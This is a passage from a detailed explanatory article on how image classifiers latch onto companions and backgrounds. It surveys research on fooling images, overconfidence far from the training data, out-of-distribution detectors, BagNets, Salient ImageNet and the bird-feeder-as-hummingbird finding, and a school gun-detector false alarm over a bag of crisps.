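p(x) · exp(β · s(x)),

where β sets how heavily the score counts. Of all the ways to reach a given average score, this one stays closest to natural images. They draw the images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and have applied the method to features in DINOv3, DINOv2's successor.

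A set of generated images reveals more than the single highest-scoring image does but, as with DEXTER, the water may come from the image generator. If nine in ten natural goldfish pictures contain water, and water adds nothing to the score, nine in ten generated goldfish will still be in water. A developer would have to compare how often water appears in the generated images and in natural photographs before attributing it to the classifier.

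### Guesses tested on photographs

Tagade and Rumbelow also used their images to make predictions, which they tested on ResNet-18. The image for "academic gown" prominently shows a light-skinned face, so they predicted lower accuracy for darker-skinned wearers. They collected 50 photographs of each group from the internet. Accuracy was 72.5 per cent for lighter-skinned wearers and 60 per cent for darker-skinned wearers, with average confidences in "academic gown" of 0.62 and 0.54. Accuracy differed in the predicted direction, but with samples this small, chance alone would produce a difference as large nearly one time in five. The 72.5 per cent figure also can't be exact, since 72.5 per cent of 50 photographs is 36.25.

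Their second prediction was that ResNet-18 would mistake mortarboards, the flat graduation caps, for academic gowns when a face was present, because the generated image for "mortarboard" showed a much weaker face than the one for "academic gown". Accuracy was 92.3 per cent on mortarboards without faces and 70.5 per cent on mortarboards with faces, even though they had excluded pictures with gowns from the second group. Average confidence in "academic gown" rose from 0.05 without faces to 0.25 with them.

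This is better evidence than the first test because Tagade and Rumbelow predicted which wrong label the classifier would give as well as the fall in accuracy. Comparing the images of two rival classes also partly makes up for what visualising one logit alone leaves out. But they don't say how many mortarboard photographs they used, and a cap on someone's head differs from a cap on its own in angle and size as well as in having a face below it. Removing the faces from the same photographs would have separated the effect of the face from the effects of angle and size.

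In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) had already made predictions of this kind and tested them on many more photographs. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through Inception-V1 and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged the activations on a map with similar ones close together, divided the map into cells, and generated an image for the average activation in each cell. They also estimated which classes each cell supported.

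When the researchers compared the cells for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one that favoured the shark looked like the red stitching on a baseball. Its estimated effect was strongest for "baseball". They suspected that the network used the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, so they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The top label changed to "great white shark" with a small baseball and to "baseball" with a larger one.

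They tried the same approach on other pairs of classes. For example, they pasted noodles into a picture of a frying pan to change its label to "wok", but this worked less well. For each pair, they tested ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. About two in five photographs changed to the intended label, or about one in two when they chose the best corner and size for the patch. They also tested patches of random noise to check whether covering part of the picture was enough to change the label.

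The baseball is the most convincing case, because few people would have thought to try it without the map. But Carter and colleagues also had the estimated effect of each cell on each class, so the case doesn't show that the generated images were enough on their own. They tested only one network, and they warn that many comparisons produce no useful patch and that some of the images have no effect when pasted in.

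Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it. Whether the image generated from a goldfish detector shows water or fins, the developer still has to test the detector on photographs of empty ponds and of goldfish out of water.

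## Unrecognisable and unfamiliar images classified with near-certainty

Gradient ascent requires the network's weights, but a search can find high-scoring images without them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, wrote a program that altered pictures at random and kept those that scored higher, using only the confidences the classifier returned. For many ImageNet classes, it produced fooling images rather than the recognisable pictures they had hoped for.

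### Breeding pictures by trial and error

The main target was AlexNet, an early convolutional network that correctly labels about 57 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs. The search used an evolutionary algorithm that keeps an archive of the best picture found so far for each of the 1,000 classes. At each step, the program picks a picture from the archive at random, makes an altered copy and gets AlexNet's confidence in every class for that copy. The copy replaces the archived picture for any class where its confidence score is higher. A picture evolved for the lizard class can therefore become the best starfish picture, and later starfish pictures may descend from it.

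Nguyen and colleagues stored the pictures in two ways. In the pixel encoding, each of the 65,536 pixels had its own three numbers, for hue, saturation and brightness. The search started from random noise, and about a tenth of the numbers were changed in each copy at first, and fewer later.

The other encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position (x, y) and returns its colour. Running it once for every pixel draws the whole picture. Its units compute simple functions such as sine waves and bell curves. Passing x through a bell curve centred on the middle makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and passing y through a sine wave gives a pattern that repeats from top to bottom. Changing one weight can alter the entire picture in a coordinated way.

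CPPNs can draw recognisable things. Users of the website Picbreeder had evolved CPPN pictures by choosing which ones to breed from, and had named the results. AlexNet's first guess was often related to the name. The encoding alone therefore doesn't explain why the fooling images were unrecognisable.

With the pixel encoding, the median confidence across the classes was 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99 per cent or more. With CPPNs, the median was 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's median of 86.7 per cent on the real validation photographs it classified correctly. Its median on all the validation photographs was 60.3 per cent.

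The median for pixels was low more because the search was weak than because AlexNet was hard to fool. When Nguyen and colleagues used gradient ascent instead, they reached 99.99 per cent confidence with images that were still mostly unrecognisable. The task was also much easier on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, where both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99 per cent within 200 generations.

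### Orange, blue and too many buttons

Many of the CPPN images show features of their class. The starfish image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the baseball image has red stitching on white, and the remote control image has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not a whole object.

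The starfish image is the closest of these to the imagined goldfish detector, since it includes the blue of the starfish's surroundings. But the blue may have come from an ancestor that scored well for another class, and stayed because it didn't lower the starfish score. Painting over the blue and measuring the confidence again would show whether it mattered. The search also maximised confidence rather than the logit, so the image had to score higher as a starfish than as any other sea creature, and blue alone might not have been enough for that.

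The search did worst on cats and dogs, possibly because ImageNet has many similar breeds, whose classes compete with each other. To score highly as a Japanese spaniel, an image must score much lower as a Blenheim spaniel. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that AlexNet had learned cats and dogs better because it had seen so many of them. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

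Nguyen and colleagues tested the repeated patterns by removing the extra copies of an element, which in many images lowered the confidence slightly. They concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object, because a network that had learned the structure should give a lower score to a remote control with too many buttons. The small drops may understate the effect, because near 100 per cent, confidence changes little when the logits change. A fall from 99.99 to 99 per cent means that the class's logit lead over all its rivals combined has halved, from about 9.2 to 4.6.

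### Other networks, and retraining

Many fooling images evolved for one network get the same label from another, which suggests that they exploit more than accidents of one network's training. Nguyen and colleagues compared two copies of the same architecture, trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. On average, the two copies gave the same label to 64 per cent of the images evolved for one of them. Both copies gave at least 99 per cent confidence to only 6 per cent of the images.

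AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7 per cent of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet to 17.3 per cent of those evolved for AlexNet. Random guessing would give 0.1 per cent. Networks with different architectures therefore learn some of the same patterns from the same photographs, but most of the images depend on details of the network they were evolved for. When the search used the average confidence of three networks, it still found images with an average of at least 90 per cent for 231 classes within 4,000 generations.

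An obvious remedy is to train the classifier on fooling images labelled as such. Nguyen and colleagues added a 1,001st class to ImageNet, filled it with 9,000 fooling images and trained a new network. When they ran the CPPN search again on this network, the median confidence fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on the original photographs.

The new network seems to have learned to recognise the style of CPPN images. It put 45 of 70 Picbreeder pictures in the new class, although those pictures were recognisable and it had not been trained on any like them. A network that rejects this style could still be fooled by images made in another way. On MNIST, where CPPN images look more like the digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not help. The median confidence fell to 72.5 per cent for one retrained network, but it was back at 99.15 per cent for the last.

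### Far from the training data

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier divides up all possible pictures, including the vast majority that resemble no photograph. Training fixes the boundaries between classes only near the training photographs. The region labelled "starfish" can be far larger than the part of it that contains starfish photographs, and an image deep inside the region can get a high confidence because it is far from any boundary. (They suggest that a model which also estimates how probable a picture is might be harder to fool.)

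Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a result of this kind for a large family of networks. A ReLU is a unit that computes max(0, x), so it passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from such units and weighted sums computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces. Any line leading away from the training data therefore has a last bend, after which every logit changes at a constant rate.

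The idea already appears with a single input. Suppose a classifier chooses between goldfish and tench by one number x, the amount of orange in the picture, and that x lies between 0 and 1 in every training photograph. The goldfish logit minus the tench logit is

4x − 2 − 3 · max(0, x − 1).

| Amount of orange | Goldfish logit minus tench logit | Confidence in goldfish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% |
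| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 4 | 98% |
| 10 | 11 | 99.998% |

The ReLU unit reduces the slope from 4 to 1 where the training data end, which only slows the rise. Unless the slope after the last bend is exactly zero, one class's lead grows without limit and its confidence approaches 100 per cent. Hein and colleagues' theorem extends this to any number of inputs and classes. For almost any picture, multiplying all its values by a large enough number brings the confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in the same region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak.

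Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, doesn't prevent this. With a constant of 10, the confidence at x = 10 falls to 75 per cent, but at x = 100 it is still above 99.99 per cent. Rejecting low-confidence pictures doesn't help either, because these unfamiliar pictures are classified with high confidence. Some other kinds of classifier, such as radial basis function networks, behave differently. In these networks, each training example contributes less to the logits the farther it is from the input. Far from all the examples, the logits are nearly equal, so the classifier is close to undecided.

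The theorem shows that nothing in the structure of a ReLU network makes it less confident as pictures become stranger, so low confidence on strange pictures has to come from training. It does not prove that fooling images exist, because it relies on scaling inputs up without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that pixel values have a maximum, and Nguyen and colleagues' images all lie within the normal range.

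Hein and colleagues trained networks on batches that were half noise images and penalised any confident answer on the noise. The networks remained confident on other images close to the noise. A stronger version searched near each noise image for the one that produced the most confident answer, then trained the network to be less confident on it. This lowered confidence on noise and on photographs from unrelated datasets, with similar accuracy on the original task. The tests used only small images, such as MNIST digits and photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset.

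### Photographs chosen because a classifier failed

Classifiers also make confident errors on ordinary photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected two sets of such photographs in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-O contains 2,000 photographs of things that belong to no ImageNet class, such as rust-like verdigris on metal.

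Researchers built ImageNet-A by downloading photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and removing every one that either of two ResNet-50 networks classified correctly. They also removed those in which the correct class received more than 15 per cent confidence, limited how often the same misclassification could appear, and chose clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 survived the first filter and 80 reached the final set.

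A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17 per cent of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with about 90 per cent or more for ordinary photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90 per cent of ImageNet-A right. The photographs were selected to produce a low score, so 2.17 per cent isn't the accuracy to expect in use. The failure of other architectures on these photographs is more informative. The best vision transformer they tested, trained on the same ImageNet data as the ResNet-50, reached 28.2 per cent.

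They attribute many errors to colour, texture and background. They tested this in one case by changing the colours of a picture that had been confidently labelled "banana", and the classifier then labelled it correctly. Its label for a swimming alligator changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel from one video frame to the next, which is hard to attribute to any single cue.

ImageNet-O pictures have no correct label, so the test is whether a classifier is less confident about them than about ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues ranked the 2,000 pictures together with ordinary validation photographs, from least to most confident, and calculated a score that is 100 per cent if all the unfamiliar pictures come first. A random order scores about 16.7 per cent. ResNet-50 scored 16.2 per cent, so its confidence did not help to identify the unfamiliar pictures. Here too they had selected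 the pictures for ResNet-50's high confidence, but other networks did little better. The best transformer scored 24.8 per cent.

Classifiers have since become much better on ImageNet-A. In *DINOv3* (2025), a simple classifier trained on the features of the DINOv3 network reached 86.9 per cent. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6 per cent, slightly above the human estimate, for a network that was trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures and chose among the class names without any training on ImageNet's labels. A new set of photographs filtered against the best current networks, as ImageNet-A was against ResNet-50, would presumably be harder for them.

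### Rejecting what the classifier does not know

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector that decides whether to accept its answer. The simplest detectors reject a picture if the highest confidence is below a threshold. Others use the logits directly. With two classes, logits of 12 and 10 give the same confidences as 2 and 0, but the larger logits may indicate that the picture contains more of the features the network responds to. A third type compares the network's internal activations for the picture with those for the training photographs. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far apart they are, adjusting for how much the activations normally vary in each direction.

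Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such detectors in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, then counted how many unfamiliar pictures it also accepted. The table gives the best result on each set for EVA02-L, their most accurate classifier.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
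| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The ImageNet-O result is inflated because EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that overlaps with ImageNet-O. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such training makes their test trivial. Choosing the best of 21 detectors separately for each set also inflates the figures, because a developer doesn't know in advance which unfamiliar pictures will arrive.

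Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 mislabelled pictures from ImageNet's validation set that show nothing from any of the thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet labels "electric ray". More than half show close relatives of the class on their label. ImageNet's builders had accepted every picture as a member of its labelled class, so these are about the hardest unfamiliar pictures one could choose, at the opposite extreme from Nguyen and colleagues' patterns.

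Another approach uses networks that match pictures with captions. The detector compares the picture with the thousand class names and a long list of other names, and rejects it if too much of the similarity is to the other names. Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model write 20 close relatives of each class for this list. The best network, SigLIP 2, still accepted 51 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures. It accepted only 6 per cent when the list included the pictures' true names. The network can evidently tell a Denison barb from an electric ray, but the detector works much better when the list includes the barb's name.

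### Fooling images for newer networks and detectors

Fooling images are a harder test of detectors, because whoever makes them can aim for high confidence. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) starts from a photograph that the network classifies correctly and changes it by at least a set amount while keeping the network's label the same. On CIFAR-10, the pictures become coloured noise while the network's confidence stays near 100 per cent. Detectors based on confidence or on the logits flagged none of them, but a Mahalanobis detector flagged them all. An attacker who took that detector into account could still evade it while keeping the label.

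These pictures may retain more of the object than they appear to. A second, separately trained network recognised 48.5 per cent of the most altered ones, compared with about 15 per cent when Borji added the same amount of random noise instead. The evidence that people cannot recognise the pictures is weak, because only five took part in the test.

CLIP and related models have fooling images too. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for single images that match many captions at once. CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two vectors and measures how closely their directions match, with 1 as a perfect match. Real pictures score only about 0.3 with their own captions. At each step, the researchers' program raised the score of the caption that matched worst.

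One image, made to match the titles of ten famous paintings, got a CLIP score of 0.54 or 0.55 with every title, while the Mona Lisa scored 0.32 with its own. Another, made to match 25 ImageNet classes, scored higher than 99.92 per cent of the validation photographs of those classes. An image found by an evolutionary search that didn't use CLIP's weights scored higher than 97.92 per cent of them.

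The first image matches all ten titles almost equally, so a softmax over the titles would not give any one of them a near-certain probability. The danger is in image search, which ranks images by how well they match a caption, so a single fooling image could come first for many different searches.

Freiberger and colleagues trace the weakness to a gap between the directions CLIP uses for pictures and those it uses for captions. Photographs lie on the picture side of the gap, but an unnatural image can cross it and come closer to many captions than any photograph does. Narrowing the gap cut the share of photographs that such images outscored from 99.92 to 3.2 per cent, but new images made against the altered network still outscored up to 63 per cent of photographs. A separate detector recognised one type of fooling image with 99 per cent accuracy, but it had been trained on images made by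 the same method.

A network that does well on unfamiliar photographs can still be fooled. One of the networks that Freiberger and colleagues fooled was a version of SigLIP. *Perception Encoder* lists its accuracy on ImageNet-A as 76.5 per cent, far above anything Hendrycks and colleagues had measured.

### The bag of crisps

On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system raised an alarm over a student's bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026), the student, Taki Allen, had been eating Doritos with friends while waiting for a ride home. Four teenagers allege that police officers arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched them, although the alert had already been cancelled. In November 2026, they sued the school district, the police and Omnilert, the company behind the system, as CBS News' *Baltimore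 County students sue over AI system* (2026) also reports. The complaint, quoted in Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (2026), accuses school officials of using the technology without protocols against false alerts.

Omnilert's software searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that resemble firearms. If the estimated likelihood of a threat is high enough, the company's staff review the alert before passing it to the school, where officials decide whether to involve the police. The outcome for the students therefore depended on several human decisions as well as the classifier.

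A single false alarm can't establish that this is another network that learned the wrong thing. Even a detector that relies only on the shape of guns will sometimes find that shape elsewhere, and the detector in this case monitors more than 7,000 cameras. If it checked one frame per second from each camera for eight hours a day, it would examine about 200 million frames daily. An error rate of one in 100 million would produce about two false alarms a day.

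The alarm also doesn't show which feature caused it. The outline of the crumpled bag, light reflected from the foil, the way the student held it or a blurred frame could each have raised the score. Finding out would require the original footage, the detector and altered frames, for example with a phone in place of the bag, or with the bag erased and the hands left unchanged. If the score stayed high without the bag, the detector would have been responding to the hands or the posture.

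## Dumbbells with arms and tench with fingers: parts and companions learned as the object

If the student's hands did contribute to the gun alarm, there is a precedent from ten years earlier. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) published four images of dumbbells that a network had generated with muscular arms attached. They concluded that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell", perhaps because it had never been shown one without an arm holding it.

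These images resemble the imagined goldfish detector's picture of water, except that they still contain the object. They suggest that arms raised the dumbbell score, but the post reports no test on photographs of bare arms or of dumbbells on a rack. If the network had ImageNet's classes, which include barbells, arms would also have done little to separate dumbbells from barbells, since people lift both.

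### Fingers as evidence for a fish

A generated image shows several parts together without showing how much each one adds to the score. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built a network for which this is easy to work out. BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 in which they replaced many of the three-by-three filters with filters covering a single position. Each feature in the last layer therefore depends only on a small square patch of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. From each patch p the network computes 2,048 features, f_p, and multiplies them by the weights of class c, w_c. The logit for the class is the average over all N patches:

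z_c = (w_c · f₁ + w_c · f₂ + … + w_c · f_N) / N.

A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6 per cent of photographs, even though each patch covers only about 2 per cent of a standard ImageNet input. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet's.

Brendel and Bethge then ran the BagNets on ImageNet's validation photographs and picked out the patches with the highest logits for each class. For tench, these patches often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. People in the photographs typically hold the fish up like a trophy, so a hand is a good predictor of the label.

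The paper supports a weaker claim than the popular story, as told on the blog AI Weirdness, that the network was looking for human fingers when it should have been looking for a fish. The highest-scoring patches need not contribute most to the total score. Suppose a photograph has 100 patches, of which four show fingers and score 20 each, 40 show the fish and score 4 each, and the rest score zero. The fish contributes 160 and the fingers 80, yet the four highest-scoring patches all show fingers.

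Images from BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, are independent evidence that the association comes from the photographs. Its images for "tench", shown on AI Weirdness, depict men holding something green and speckled, with many pink fingers and no clear head or tail.

BagNets recognised book jackets mainly by the text on the cover, so text on T-shirts and websites also counted as evidence for a book jacket. However, not every companion mattered, since the BagNets largely ignored the forest in a photograph of a deer.

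### Scales and fins that form no fish

A BagNet's average doesn't depend on where the patches are, so it can recognise a goldfish from scales and fins in any arrangement. Extra parts also raise the score. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would. A search could therefore maximise a BagNet's goldfish logit without joining the parts into a fish. VGG's goldfish image in Rumbelow and Watkins's post has scales and fins but no single goldfish, which is what one would expect a BagNet to produce.

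VGG seems to make little use of its ability to combine information from the whole picture. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with an algorithm that keeps the overall statistics of a network's activations while moving the parts around. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. The algorithm preserves the kind of statistics that VGG computes, which makes the test easier for VGG than for a person.

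A second test doesn't have this problem. Brendel and Bethge blanked out separate squares of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, blanking them together changes the logit by the sum of the separate changes. VGG-16 came close to this sum when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated from it more, so their output depends more on how distant parts relate.

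### Texture or local shape

Another experiment from 2019, also led by Robert Geirhos, seemed to show that convolutional networks rely on texture more than shape. The researchers made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. People tended to name the shape, while the networks tended to name the texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this reading. They point out that the added texture included colours and pieces of outline, and that it covered the background as well as the object. Participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape. A forced choice also shows only which cue a network follows when two conflict. The network might prefer texture then and still depend more on shape in ordinary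 photographs.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 broad categories. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt shape, smoothed the surfaces to reduce texture, or removed the colour. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table shows how much of their normal accuracy people and networks kept.

| | Squares of 75 pixels shuffled | Squares of 37 pixels shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
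|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence. But by their own measurements, smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture, while shuffling the small squares left about 18 per cent of the shape. This difference in strength could explain some of the gap between 80 and 28 per cent. Shuffling also creates sharp new edges, which may themselves disrupt the network's features.

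The result counts against treating ResNet-50 as a BagNet. The small squares are slightly larger than BagNet's largest patches, so a network that used only evidence from such patches should have performed fairly well. The basic ResNet-50 apparently needs patterns larger than 37 pixels, but is much less sensitive to how pieces of 75 pixels fit together.

The two accounts differ less for the goldfish than their titles suggest. Scales are mostly texture and a fin is local shape, and a network could use both without detecting the outline of a whole fish. Neither experiment distinguishes reliance on the fish from reliance on what appears with it, since an angler's fingers also have a shape and a texture.

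### Searching for companions by the thousand

The discovery about the tench depended on someone looking at the patches for that class. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, developed a more systematic search. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations, because the features of such networks are easier to interpret. For each class, they multiplied the average value of each of the 2,048 last-layer features by its weight in the class's logit. They kept the five features with the largest products, which were the ones that added most to the logit on average.

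Five crowd workers then judged each feature from the five photographs that activated it most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the photographs altered to strengthen it. If at least three workers said the feature showed a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi labelled it spurious, their term for a shortcut feature. They labelled 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, in 93 of the 232 classes. One was "fingers" for the class "band aid". For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

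To test whether an ordinary ResNet-50 used the same features, they added noise to the highlighted regions of 65 photographs per feature. For the class "drake", noise over either of two spurious features, one of them water, lowered accuracy by more than 41 percentage points, while noise over core features such as the bird's head lowered it by less than 5.

However, the spurious regions were often larger and so received more noise in total. Singla and Feizi also report results with stronger noise on the core regions, to make the totals similar. Noise over a core feature of the drake then lowered accuracy by 17 points, still less than noise over its companions. For two other birds, the core features now mattered more. Noise over a core feature of the jacamar lowered accuracy by 38 points, compared with 22 for a spurious one, and for the coucal the figures were 42 and 28.

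One example is the rock beauty, a fish class in ImageNet. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 96 per cent of the class's training photographs correctly, but adding noise over a background feature lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points. This is good evidence that the surroundings affect the score of a real fish class. It doesn't show that the network would label an empty reef "rock beauty", because the fish was still in the photographs and the noise itself may have introduced misleading patterns.

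*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 features spurious, and 357 classes had at least one. Whether a feature is spurious can depend on the class. One that seems to detect mountains is core for "volcano" but spurious for "marmot".

They also tested 42 trained networks, comparing each one's accuracy when noise was added around the object with its accuracy when noise was added to the object itself. They divided the difference by the largest difference possible for a network with the same average accuracy under noise, so that the score wouldn't depend on how well a network tolerated noise overall. A score of 1 means the greatest possible reliance on the object. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23, and CLIP's transformers, choosing among class names without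 further training, scored lowest. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, a CLIP transformer was the network most like people. The two results are compatible, because a network can be good at recognising shapes and still use the shape of a companion.

### Feeders without hummingbirds

Noise tests don't show whether a companion alone can produce the label. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues tested this with real photographs that contained the companion but not the object.

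Their search also starts from a perturbation-resistant ResNet-50 and the products of its features and weights. But it looks for combinations of these products that vary strongly from one training photograph of a class to another, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. The logit of class k can then be written as

z_k(x) = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …,

where each α is the contribution of one combination to the score of picture x.

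Neuhaus and colleagues' method can reveal companions that appear in only some of the photographs. A bird feeder is visible in about 15 per cent of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs, and part of one in another 15 per cent. Suppose a feeder adds 8 to the logit in 15 per cent of photographs, and a wing pattern adds 2 in every photograph. The feeder's average contribution is only 1.2, less than the wing pattern's, but it varies far more. Singla and Feizi's method, which ranks features by their average contribution, did not find the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues' method can miss a companion whose contribution does not vary. If every goldfish photograph contained the same amount of water, the water's contribution would become part of the constant.

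For each class, they started from plain grey and generated images for the 128 combinations that varied most, limiting how far each image could depart from grey. They kept the ten images with the highest confidence in the class. A researcher looked at these images alongside training photographs and heatmaps, and marked a combination as spurious if the image mainly showed something other than the object and the photographs and heatmaps agreed. This took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 230 classes.

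One of the images for "hummingbird" shows a feeder and no bird, much like Rumbelow and Watkins's picture of water without fish. The network had also learned hummingbirds, but this image maximises only one of the contributions to the logit.

Neuhaus and colleagues next sorted nine million photographs by the contribution of the spurious feature and looked for ones that four networks all assigned to the class although the object was absent. They found between 77 and 179 for each of the classes they illustrate. Many of those for "hummingbird" showed red flowers, so they added pictures of feeders from Flickr. Ten pictures without a hummingbird were classified as "hummingbird" with confidences of 78 to 94 per cent. Two of them showed bees on a feeder, and the networks still classified them as "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

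This confirms that a companion alone can produce a confident label, as assumed in the goldfish passage. As with ImageNet-A, the researchers kept only photographs that the networks got wrong, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all feeder pictures would be labeled "hummingbird".

The jet of water in photographs of fireboats and fountains is a more direct parallel to the water shared by goldfish and tench. The jet appears more often with "fireboat", and networks label many pictures of fountains as fireboats. A companion shared by two classes can therefore still strongly favour one of them, as in the case where water adds an extra 2 to the goldfish logit.

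Neuhaus and colleagues also collected 75 companion pictures for each of 100 features, this time requiring only two of the four networks to make the mistake. They measured how often a network gives a real example of the class a higher probability than a companion picture. A score of 1 means it always does, and 0.5 is chance. A large convolutional network trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes averaged 0.803, and a vision transformer averaged 0.850. The transformer's higher score may be due to how the pictures were selected, because all four networks used to select them were convolutional.

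The same transformer architecture reached 0.917 when pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus. When a companion has its own class, that class competes for the label, much as tench competes with goldfish in empty water. This doesn't always work, since "flagpole" was still strongly affected by the US flag even though ImageNet-21K also has a class for flags.

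### The same companions in vision transformers

More recent searches examine transformers directly. A transformer can process a picture with a patch missing, so Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed each of the 196 patches in turn and recorded how much confidence in the correct class fell. They then divided the largest fall from removing a patch outside the annotators' box around the object by the largest fall from removing one inside it.

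Among correctly classified photographs, this ratio averaged 0.64 for a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels and 0.35 for one trained with DINO, a method that learns features without labels. For the first network, it averaged 3.84 for pucks and 3.35 for ping-pong balls. These objects can be smaller than one patch, and the networks often responded to the players instead. "Space bar" had the highest average, 4.99, but an annotator's box around a space bar excludes the rest of the keyboard, which is a relevant cue. Removing one patch at a time can also miss a companion that covers several patches. If an angler's two hands each provide enough evidence for "tench", removing part of one may change very little.

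Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to automate the judgement that crowd workers and researchers had made. They trained a second network to break a vision transformer's internal calculations into simpler features, and estimated how strongly each one influences the class's own feature. They then counted how often the two are active together in photographs of the class from ImageNet and two other collections. They flag a feature as spurious if its influence is strong but the two are rarely active together. The method flagged the bird feeder for "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car", the same companions that Neuhaus and colleagues had found with a convolutional network. This agreement suggests that the networks learned these companions from the training photographs, though Chen and colleagues show only these two classes.

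Their rule would probably fail on the tench and the imagined goldfish. The rule counts a feature as causal if it has a strong influence and often appears with the class. Fingers in most photographs of tench, or water in every photograph of a goldfish, would meet both conditions. The two extra collections help only if their photographs separate the feature from the class, for instance by showing a tench that nobody is holding.

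## Backgrounds without the object, and objects on the wrong background

Chen and colleagues' rule can't separate a goldfish from water that appears in every goldfish photograph, but researchers can do so by cutting photographs apart and recombining the pieces. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with a collection called ImageNet-9. They merged 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The fish class combines ImageNet's sixteen fish, so goldfish and tench share a label. Water does little to distinguish those two from each other, but it could be a strong cue for the fish class.

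### Recombining objects and backgrounds

ImageNet-9 has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures per class, and Xiao and colleagues made seven altered versions of them. Three versions remove the object. One puts a black rectangle over it, one covers it with copies of a strip of background from the same picture, and one blackens the object but leaves its outline visible. They avoided filling the hole with a neural network because it might have learned to put an insect on a flower. A fourth version shows the object on black. The last three put the object on a background from another picture in the same class, a random class or the next class in the list.

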